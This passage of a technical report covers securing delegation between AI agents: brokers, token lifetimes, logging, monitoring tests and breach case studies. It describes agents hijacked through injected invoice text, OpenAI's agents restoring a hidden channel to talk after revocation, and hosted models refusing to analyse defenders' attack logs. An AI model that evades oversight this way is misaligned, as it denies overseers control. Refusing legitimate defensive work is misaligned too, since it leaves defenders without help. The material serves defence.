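The last attack succeeds because extracting text is the reader's job, and no token can show that the text is accurate. The invoice agent might copy the false number into a comment, which it is allowed to write, and someone who trusts the comment might pay the wrong account.

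The example also depends on Maria choosing the invoices from a list. If she had typed "sort out October", a program would have had to translate her words into permissions. A model could do this, but it should be given only her request, not the invoices. A vague request will still tend to produce broad permissions.

A hijacked invoice agent could also give its reader sub-agent all 80 of its actions, because attenuation allows a child as much authority as its parent. The broker should therefore set a maximum authority for each type of sub-agent, like the roles in Cai and colleagues' capability registry.

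### How four frameworks compare

*Delegation Without Trust* derives eight requirements from four threats: the confused deputy, token theft and reuse, privilege escalation through prompt injection, and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority.

| Requirement | Threats it addresses |
|---|---|
| R1: Every delegation traces back to a person's grant | Confused deputy, compromised sub-agent |
| R2: Each delegation can only narrow authority | Confused deputy, escalation, compromised sub-agent |
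| R3: Tokens work only for their holder | Token theft |
| R4: Credentials are short-lived | Token theft, escalation |
| R5: Keys and secrets change automatically | Token theft |
| R6: Revocation quickly reaches every point that checks tokens | Confused deputy, compromised sub-agent |
| R7: A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its delegations | All, by helping investigators |
| R8: Software outside the model decides what is allowed | All |

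They consider R8 the most important, because a system that lets the model control access will grant access to whoever hijacks the model.

The researchers first built a deliberately unprotected system that gave every agent the same broad bearer token and let the model decide which actions to allow. All four attacks succeeded, which was almost inevitable given the system's design. The researchers then examined the default protections of three agent frameworks and of MCP's authorisation specification.

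| System | How the researchers examined it | Requirements met by default | Threats prevented by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran a real workflow with a scripted agent in place of a model | None | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None | None |
| MCP, July 2026 revision | Read the specification | R4 fully; R1, R3, R5, R6 and R8 partly | Token theft, partly |

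A scripted agent is a reasonable choice for LangGraph, because the untrusted-model rule assumes that the attacker controls the model. The results for CrewAI and AutoGen are somewhat weaker evidence, because the researchers read the code but did not run the attacks.

The three frameworks do not claim to be authorisation systems, so the zeros mean that developers have to add their own protection, not that every application built with these frameworks is open to attack. The paper also cites a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which found that LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit did not check each call's actual values against the agent's authority by default.

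No existing standard meets all eight requirements, but by the researchers' own ratings, SPIFFE and Biscuit together would fully meet six and partly meet the other two, revocation and logging. The remaining work is to combine them, and the researchers found no standard that specifies how to do that for delegation between agents.

### What the broker test shows

The researchers then wrote a broker of about 160 lines in Python. It gives each agent a separate identity, issues a narrower token at every delegation, checks every tool call and records the delegation chain. It blocked all four threats, as well as 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a caveat or using a token derived from a revoked one. It also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens.

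The main experiment used 2,000 randomly generated delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, and measured how many of those actions a compromised sub-agent could take. The sub-agent could take all 8,100 every time when a bearer token was passed down unchanged, and 1.5 on average with the broker.

Both figures follow from the set-up. The sub-agent could do everything with the bearer token because the token allowed everything. The broker allowed exactly the delegated task, so the average of 1.5 is the average size of the tasks. If the tasks had averaged 40 actions, the result would have been 40. The researchers acknowledge that the size of the reduction depends on these choices. They put more weight on the finding that the sub-agent's reach under the broker stays the same when the company adds more tools and data. That is an advantage, provided that someone defines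 the tasks narrowly.

The sub-agent can also affect more than the 1.5 suggests, because that figure doesn't count the actions of other agents that trust the sub-agent's output. The reader in Maria's example has one permitted action but can influence the comments on 40 invoices.

The paper's claim that the broker blocks confused-deputy attacks needs a similar qualification. The broker stops an agent from using authority that nobody delegated for the task. But if the task is to pay an invoice and an attacker has changed the account number on it, the payment is still within the delegated authority, so the broker allows it unless a rule also limits the recipient. A broker also does little to narrow permission to run shell commands, so an agent with that permission needs an isolated machine too.

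Rejecting 200,000 invalid tokens adds little evidence, since a random guess has practically no chance of matching a well-made signature. In a more informative test, the attacker had both the stolen token and the victim's identity, and the token worked. The whole defence therefore depends on how well the system protects agents' private keys and checks their identities.

The broker took about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision on a laptop. That is too short to include a trip across a network, so a central broker would be slower, though still usually much faster than the model. The test did not include a live model, and the researchers had not connected the broker to any of the frameworks, so the test did not measure how much legitimate work the broker would block. Blocking legitimate work was the main drawback of the related defence that Muruaga tested.

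VotalAI sells a product based on the same principles. It has not released the broker's code, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly. The argument is still sound because it rests on long-established ideas about access control, not on the test's figures. A company can get more useful figures from its own system by comparing the actions each sub-agent's token allowed over a month with the actions the sub-agent took. If the tokens allowed 500 actions and the agents used five, the permissions are too wide.

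### MCP's authorisation rules

The July 2026 revision of the MCP specification treats each MCP server as a service protected by OAuth. According to *Delegation Without Trust*, every token must be issued for a particular server. A malicious server that receives an agent's token therefore can't use it at another server that follows the specification.

A thief can still use a stolen bearer token at the server it was meant for. The MCP specification also does not require authority to shrink when one agent delegates to another, or provide a record of the chain of agents. Two tables in the paper rate MCP differently on key rotation, revocation and logging, so it is less clear how well the specification handles them. A company that depends on any of these should check the current specification and its own servers.

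Many servers fall well short of the specification. The paper cites a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet. Over 40% of them let anyone use their tools without authentication. The study also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each. Most operators would probably benefit more from applying the existing rules correctly than from waiting for better ones.

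A tester can begin by sending each server a request with no token, one with an expired token and one with a token meant for a different server. The server should refuse all three and accept a valid request.

MCP also has a feature called elicitation, a way to ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that an agent could use it to get the user's password and impersonate them. The protocol advises against requesting sensitive information this way, so the program that displays the questions should block requests for credentials.

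### Hand-written and learned policies

A broker needs rules about which tools an agent may use and which values it may pass to them. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which hand-written rules reduced the success rate of attacks to nearly zero. But whoever writes the rules has to anticipate every legitimate value. The rules for a travel-booking agent, for example, might have to list every destination.

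AgentGuardian learns the rules from a period of normal use. It records which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what inputs. It then groups similar inputs and has a language model turn each group into a general pattern. It also learns other limits, such as on the time of day and the length of a task. Ordinary software outside the model then checks each call against these rules.

Abaev and colleagues tested it on a research assistant and an IT support system, both running on GPT-4.1. For each system, it learned from 60 legitimate requests and was then tested on 40 new legitimate requests and 10 malicious or faulty ones.

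| Result | Research assistant | IT support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
| Legitimate requests wrongly rejected | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 80 |
| Legitimate requests that failed because of the model's own errors | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 6 of 80 |

Of the 80 legitimate requests, 14 (17.5%) did not go through normally. AgentGuardian correctly flagged the six model errors, such as invented file names, but users would still have noticed the interruptions.

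The test included only 20 violations, so the true share that AgentGuardian misses could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Some of the violations were also easy to recognise, such as an email address with two @ signs, where a competent attacker would use a valid one.

Abaev and colleagues describe one of the published rules as limiting a file-reading tool to text files in two folders. As printed, however, the rule's pattern has a third option that matches any path without spaces, so the tool could open text files in other folders. A reviewer could easily miss this, but a test with a file just outside the permitted folders would reveal it.

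Learned rules depend on what happens during the learning period. Abaev and colleagues assume that nobody misuses the agent during that time, but if somebody does, the policy may allow the same misuse later. The policy can also block legitimate work that is too rare to appear in the learning period. The same published rule allows file access only between 07:33 and 20:25, so a similar rule for the invoice agent would stop its first overnight run. Too few examples also produce weak rules. After ten requests, the pattern for one tool accepted practically any text.

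Abaev and colleagues did not test hand-written rules on the same tasks, so their results can't show which approach is more accurate. Until someone makes that comparison, it is safest to write the rules for the most harmful actions by hand. For the invoice agent, these would cover who can be paid and how much. Software can draft the remaining rules from the logs for a person to review.

### What official bodies recommend

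On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) contains the full text. Its main recommendations on credentials and delegation are:

- Give each agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates.
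- Use mutual TLS for all calls between agents and from agents to services.
- Keep a trusted registry, compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and refuse any agent or key that is not in it.
- Replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete.
- Prevent agents from changing their own privileges, and from starting unapproved delegations without an expiry time and a record of who granted what.
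- Check identity and authority at a central decision point for every request.

The last recommendation addresses systems that check permissions only at start-up. In one example from the guidance, an attacker compromises a scheduling component, and a customer-support agent keeps relying on stored permission decisions that should have been checked again for each request.

These recommendations fit the untrusted-model rule well. The guidance also suggests a second agent that compares new tasks with policy, but the rule would still require an ordinary check. The guidance recommends mutual TLS so that a party cannot later deny what it did (non-repudiation). Mutual TLS identifies the parties to a connection but leaves no signed record of each message, so the company still needs signed requests or protected logs.

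The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This would exclude an agent that pays suppliers, however well secured its tokens were. The guidance is not binding, and it does not specify how long a credential may last or how quickly a revocation must take effect.

NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how existing identity standards can apply to agents. The project is meant to produce a practical guide for enterprises, using commercially available technology, according to *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description, reports over 600 formal responses and still calls the project "planned".

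The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". (NIST now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".) NIST has published a summary of the responses and still accepts comments, with no fixed deadline. It has also begun a series of blog posts, including Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published on 27 October.

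NIST has already finished its more general guidance on tokens, releasing the final version on 15 September to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers (NIST, 2026). According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), the guidance covers how to issue, verify and revoke tokens and is addressed to government agencies and cloud providers.

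A company buying an agent system now can therefore cite the six-agency guidance on delegation and NIST's guidance on tokens, but it has to set its own numerical limits. For the invoice agent, the contract could require tokens that last at most five minutes, a separate key for each sub-agent, and a demonstration that a copied token fails on another machine.

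## Detecting misuse and shutting it down

Short-lived tokens and separate keys limit what a thief can do, but the company still has to notice the theft and stop the misuse. Both require records that it began keeping before the attack.

### What the logs must record

Most services log each API call with the time, the account, the request and the result. If an attacker uses an invoice agent's stolen token to read an invoice, the log shows a permitted request from the agent's account, just as it would if the agent had made the request. Only the network address and the name of the requesting program may differ, and the attacker can set that name to anything. If the attacker has hijacked the agent instead of stealing its token, even these details look normal.

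Investigators therefore need to connect each action to a person, an agent and the delegations between them. Maria's search for duplicate invoices could produce this entry:

| Field | Example | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Person and task | Maria, search for duplicates | Whose authority the agent was using |
| Agent and parent | Reader 7, which the invoice agent started at 10:02 | Which other agents may be affected |
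| Delegations | An identifier for each grant from Maria to the reader | Where the authority became too wide |
| Credential | A fingerprint of the token, never the token itself | Everything else that someone did with this token |
| Origin | The network address and the key that signed the request | Whether someone used a copy elsewhere |
| Request and decision | Read invoice 1184; allowed, with the rule that applied | Whether a rule is missing or wrong |
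| Recent input | Identifiers of the documents and memory entries the agent had read | Which text may have caused the action |

The broker and the agent platform should write these entries, because a hijacked agent could name the wrong parent or leave out the malicious invoice. The platform should also log every new agent and every write to memory, including the source of the saved text. Otherwise, investigators can't connect an action in June to an instruction the agent saved in January.

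The company can then compare the broker's log with those of the services behind it. If the invoice archive recorded 1,240 reads yesterday and the broker approved only 1,200, 40 reads bypassed the broker, perhaps with an old API key. This can reveal a theft even when each request looks normal.

### Testing the logs and the monitoring

The Cloud Security Alliance's guide has tests for all of this, spread across several categories. Huang describes what testers should try but sets few pass marks, so the pass marks in the table are suggestions.

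| Subject | What the testers do | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Have an agent open sensitive records repeatedly, then carry out a small unauthorised task that attracts little attention | An alert reaches a person both times |
| Behaviour profiles | Record normal work, then give one agent a very unusual task and several agents slightly unusual ones | The system flags both patterns |
| False alarms | Make the alarms very sensitive for a long period, then cause many real anomalies at once | Staff still find the real ones |
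| Suppressed logging | Start an agent that is set up to keep no log | The platform refuses to run it, or another log records its actions |
| Tampering | Use an agent's permissions to alter and delete old entries | Every attempt fails and raises an alarm |
| Downstream tools | Have an agent start a tool that starts another tool | One trace connects the first request to the last action |
| Erased evidence | Have an agent do something harmful and then destroy the traces | Investigators who did not see the test can work out what happened and on whose authority |
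| Personal data | Process records that contain names and card numbers | The logs are still readable but contain neither |

Huang considers downstream tools the hardest to trace, because there are too many kinds of tool for one general method. But a company only has to cover its own tools, and it can attach the same identifier to every call in a task.

One way to make tampering visible is to link the entries. Each entry gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before:

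*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. If someone changes an old entry, the codes for that entry and all later ones no longer match. An attacker who controls the log server could recompute every code or delete the newest entries, so the server should send the latest code and the entry count to a separate system every minute.

Huang also has testers delay the human response to see whether the system escalates the alert, and interrupt the channel that carries the alert. An agent may have access to that channel, so an alarm about the help desk's mail reader, for example, should not go to a mailbox where the mail reader can delete messages.

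### Signals that deserve an alarm

Five signals justify an alarm in almost any system with agents, but innocent activity will cause each of them more often than an attack will.

| Signal | Likely false alarm | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a decoy credential | The security team's own scanner found the decoy and tested it | Compare the time and address with the scanner's schedule |
| A token arrives from a new place | The cloud provider moved the agent to another region, or an employee turned on a VPN | Look up where the platform is running the agent |
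| A running agent is missing from the inventory | The agent has just started and its registration is late | Look again after five minutes, unless the agent is already using a credential |
| Agents create many others within minutes | Month-end work, or retries after an outage | Compare the number of new agents with the number of waiting tasks |
| An agent asks for a wider scope than usual | A new software version or a new kind of task | Ask the person who started the task, through a channel the agent cannot write to |

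The decoy alarm should wake someone at any hour, because nobody needs the decoy for their work. But the scanner can cause confusion during an incident, because its name doesn't show who is using it. After the Drift theft of 2025, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) advised victims in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* to look for exposed secrets with tools such as Trufflehog, an open-source scanner. Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published a detailed timeline and found that the attacker had also used Trufflehog to test a token.

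The other four signals become more useful in combination. Suppose a company has 100 agents, and each causes a false "new place" alarm on one day in 20 and a false "wider scope" alarm on one day in 50. The security team gets seven false alarms a day on average. If the two kinds of alarm are independent, the same agent causes both on the same day only about once every ten days, so the team can investigate each coincidence thoroughly. In practice they are not fully independent, since a new software version may change an agent's location and scope together.

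Hugging Face had alerts during the July 2026 break-in but did not combine them in time. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, nobody saw the whole pattern during the attack because the alerts' priority was too low. The attacker moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

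### How long a thief can use a token

Suppose a thief copies a token just after the authorisation service issues it. Let *L* be the token's lifetime, *D* the time until someone notices the misuse and *R* the time it takes to revoke the token. The exposure, which is how long the thief can use the token, is

min(*L*, *D* + *R*) if the receiving service checks for revocation
*L* if it checks only the expiry date

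If a token lasts 60 minutes, someone notices its misuse after 25 minutes and revoking it takes another 5, the exposure lasts 30 minutes. It rises to 60 if the receiving service checks only the token's expiry time. Many services do this because it is faster to verify a signed token without contacting the authorisation service, but they then accept revoked tokens until they expire.

With five-minute tokens that the thief cannot renew, the exposure is 5 minutes, and the token has expired 20 minutes before anyone notices the theft. If the thief has the refresh token and whatever else is needed to use it, short lifetimes help much less:

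| What the thief has | Service checks for revocation | Service checks only the expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| One 60-minute token | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| One 5-minute token | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 60-minute tokens and a way to renew them | 30 minutes | Up to 90 minutes |
| 5-minute tokens and a way to renew them | 30 minutes | Up to 35 minutes |

The thief gets the 90 minutes by renewing the token just before the revocation at minute 30 and using the new one for its full hour. A service that checks for revocation but caches the result for ten minutes can extend the 30 minutes to as many as 40.

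A company can measure *D* and *R* in a drill. A tester uses a decoy from outside the network without warning the staff on duty, and records when a person responds and when the service refuses the token. The time of refusal should come from the service's own log, because a management page may show a token as revoked before the revocation has taken effect everywhere.

### The response in order

Once the team believes a theft or hijacking is real, it should take six steps. The order matters because an attacker can undo some steps if the team takes them too early.

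1. **Stop issuing credentials and creating agents.** Otherwise, the attacker can replace each token and agent as fast as the team removes them. If the team can't tell which agents are affected, it should pause all of them.
2. **Revoke tokens, including refresh tokens.** This comes before stopping the agent because stolen copies also work on the attacker's machine. The team should revoke every token that the attacker could have read, along with any tokens derived from them, and disable exposed API keys. Services that check only expiry dates need a separate block on the agent's account.
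3. **Stop the compromised agent and all its descendants.** The parent field in the logs gives the list, and the operating system's processes show whether they have really stopped. The company may have to ask a supplier or customer to stop agents on their systems. Reid and colleagues describe this as losing "unilateral reach", and the contact details should be in the plan beforehand.
4. **Remove contaminated memory and scheduled tasks.** A job that starts an agent at 3 a.m. can bring the attacker's instruction back after everyone has gone home. The team should save a copy for the investigation before deleting anything.
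5. **Replace secrets.** This covers every secret within the agent's reach, including passwords in files it could open. If the team did this before the fourth step, a contaminated agent could read the new secrets and leak them too.
6. **Reconstruct what the attacker did.** The results show whom the company must inform and whether the attacker got into other systems, in which case the team repeats the earlier steps there.

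Some exceptions make sense. If an agent is sending payments to a stranger, whoever notices should stop it at once. Someone should also start copying the logs during the first step, because many systems delete old entries automatically.

Revoking credentials and deleting messages may not be enough to cut off communication between agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that, before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had been using an internal system as a message board. On 4 July the company revoked the compromised credentials, deleted the messages and fixed the flaw, but by 8 July agents had found another way to communicate. Although no outside attacker was involved, a hijacked group of agents could recover in the same way if the team leaves any of them running.

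### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors. Many customers had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept sales and support records, so Drift's owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for those accounts.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* publishes the findings of Mandiant, the security firm that investigated. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code and added a guest user. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' other systems. Salesloft's final summary adds that the attacker used GitHub access tokens and stole secrets from environment variables. CyberScoop pointed out during the investigation that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account, and the final summary doesn't explain it either.

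None of these accounts describes manipulation of the chat agent's model, so tests with injected text would not have found this weakness. A review of where Salesloft stored its customers' tokens might have found it.

The attacker used the tokens from 8 to 18 August. Larsen and colleagues at Google found that the attacker exported large amounts of data from Salesforce, including support cases, accounts and user records, then searched it for passwords and for keys to Amazon's cloud and to Snowflake, a data storage service. On 9 August the attacker also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

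Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. Tyler McLellan, a Google analyst, said in the article that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. The attacker may have taken data from fewer organisations. The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that the breach affected them.

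Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, two days after the last known misuse. In its notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not mention the token theft (Krebs on Security, 2025), so customers who read it had little reason to check for data theft.

The notice also told customers without a Salesforce connection that they were not affected. On 28 August, Google warned that all tokens stored in Drift or connected to it might be compromised. Salesloft later cancelled the remaining OAuth tokens by changing its client keys, but customers who had connected other services with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves. Mandiant dates the end of the intrusion to 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline and 16 days after the first revocation. Salesloft does not say what the attacker did during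 those 16 days.

Cloudflare, a network company, reconstructed the attack on its Salesforce account almost to the second. The table adds the signals available at each stage.

| Time in August (UTC) | What the attacker did | Possible signal |
|---|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | Logged in with Drift's credential and listed the kinds of data in the account | A token used from a new place |
| 13th, 19:33 | Examined the structure of support cases and took some customer data | Queries that a chat agent does not normally make |
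| 14th | Counted accounts and users, and looked up the limits on API use | The same |
| 16th, 19:28 | Counted the support cases | The same |
| 17th, 11:11 | Copied the text of the cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds | A second new address and a bulk export |
| 17th, 11:15 | Deleted the record of the export job | Removal of evidence |

With five-minute tokens, the attacker would have needed a new one for nearly every visit during the more than four days of exploring before the main export, although a single token would have lasted long enough for the export itself. The best chance to stop the theft was at the first login, 21 hours before any customer data left. Salesloft told its partners in September that all genuine Drift traffic came from a published list of addresses. A rule that refused other addresses would have blocked the login, provided customers had the list beforehand.

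Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, six days after the main export. The attacker had deleted the export job, but other logs remained, so Cloudflare could still establish what had been taken. The stolen data included the text of support cases but no attachments. Customers sometimes paste secrets into such cases, so Cloudflare searched the text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all, saw no sign of misuse, and informed the affected customers on 2 September.

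Customers with narrower connections had less to do. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift but had not connected it directly to Salesforce, so it considered the risk to its customers much lower. It still replaced every Drift-related secret and asked its suppliers whether the breach had affected them.

### Two incidents from 2026

In March 2026, Context AI, which makes AI agents for office work, stopped an intruder in its cloud environment, informed one affected customer and shut the environment down. Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) says the company learned only in April, partly from the web-hosting company Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens.

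Vercel was not a Context AI customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted every permission the agents requested. Vercel (2026) traced how the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and eventually decrypted environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive.

Shutting down a server does not cancel tokens already copied from it, because another company's service accepts or rejects them. Context AI should have assumed in March that every token the intruder could read was stolen. Neither company gives the date of the takeover, so it's unclear whether revoking the tokens in March would have prevented it. Vercel could have found the connection earlier by reviewing the OAuth grants its staff had approved, which is the first step in building an inventory of agents.

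Vercel's investigation shows why investigators should keep reconstructing an incident after they have a first list of victims. When Vercel's staff searched the logs more widely, they found a few more compromised accounts, and others that seemed to have been compromised separately. Vercel also warned customers to replace their secrets before deleting a project, because those secrets may still give access to other systems. It closed the incident on 16 October, about six months after its first notice.

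The Hugging Face break-in produced too many events for people to read. The company's later timeline includes about 17,600 recovered actions that the attacker took from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face used language models to put the actions in order, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. This took hours instead of days.

The first commercially hosted models Hugging Face tried refused to analyze the logs because they contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident. The model should have no credentials of its own and no tools that can change anything, because the logs contain text that an attacker wrote.
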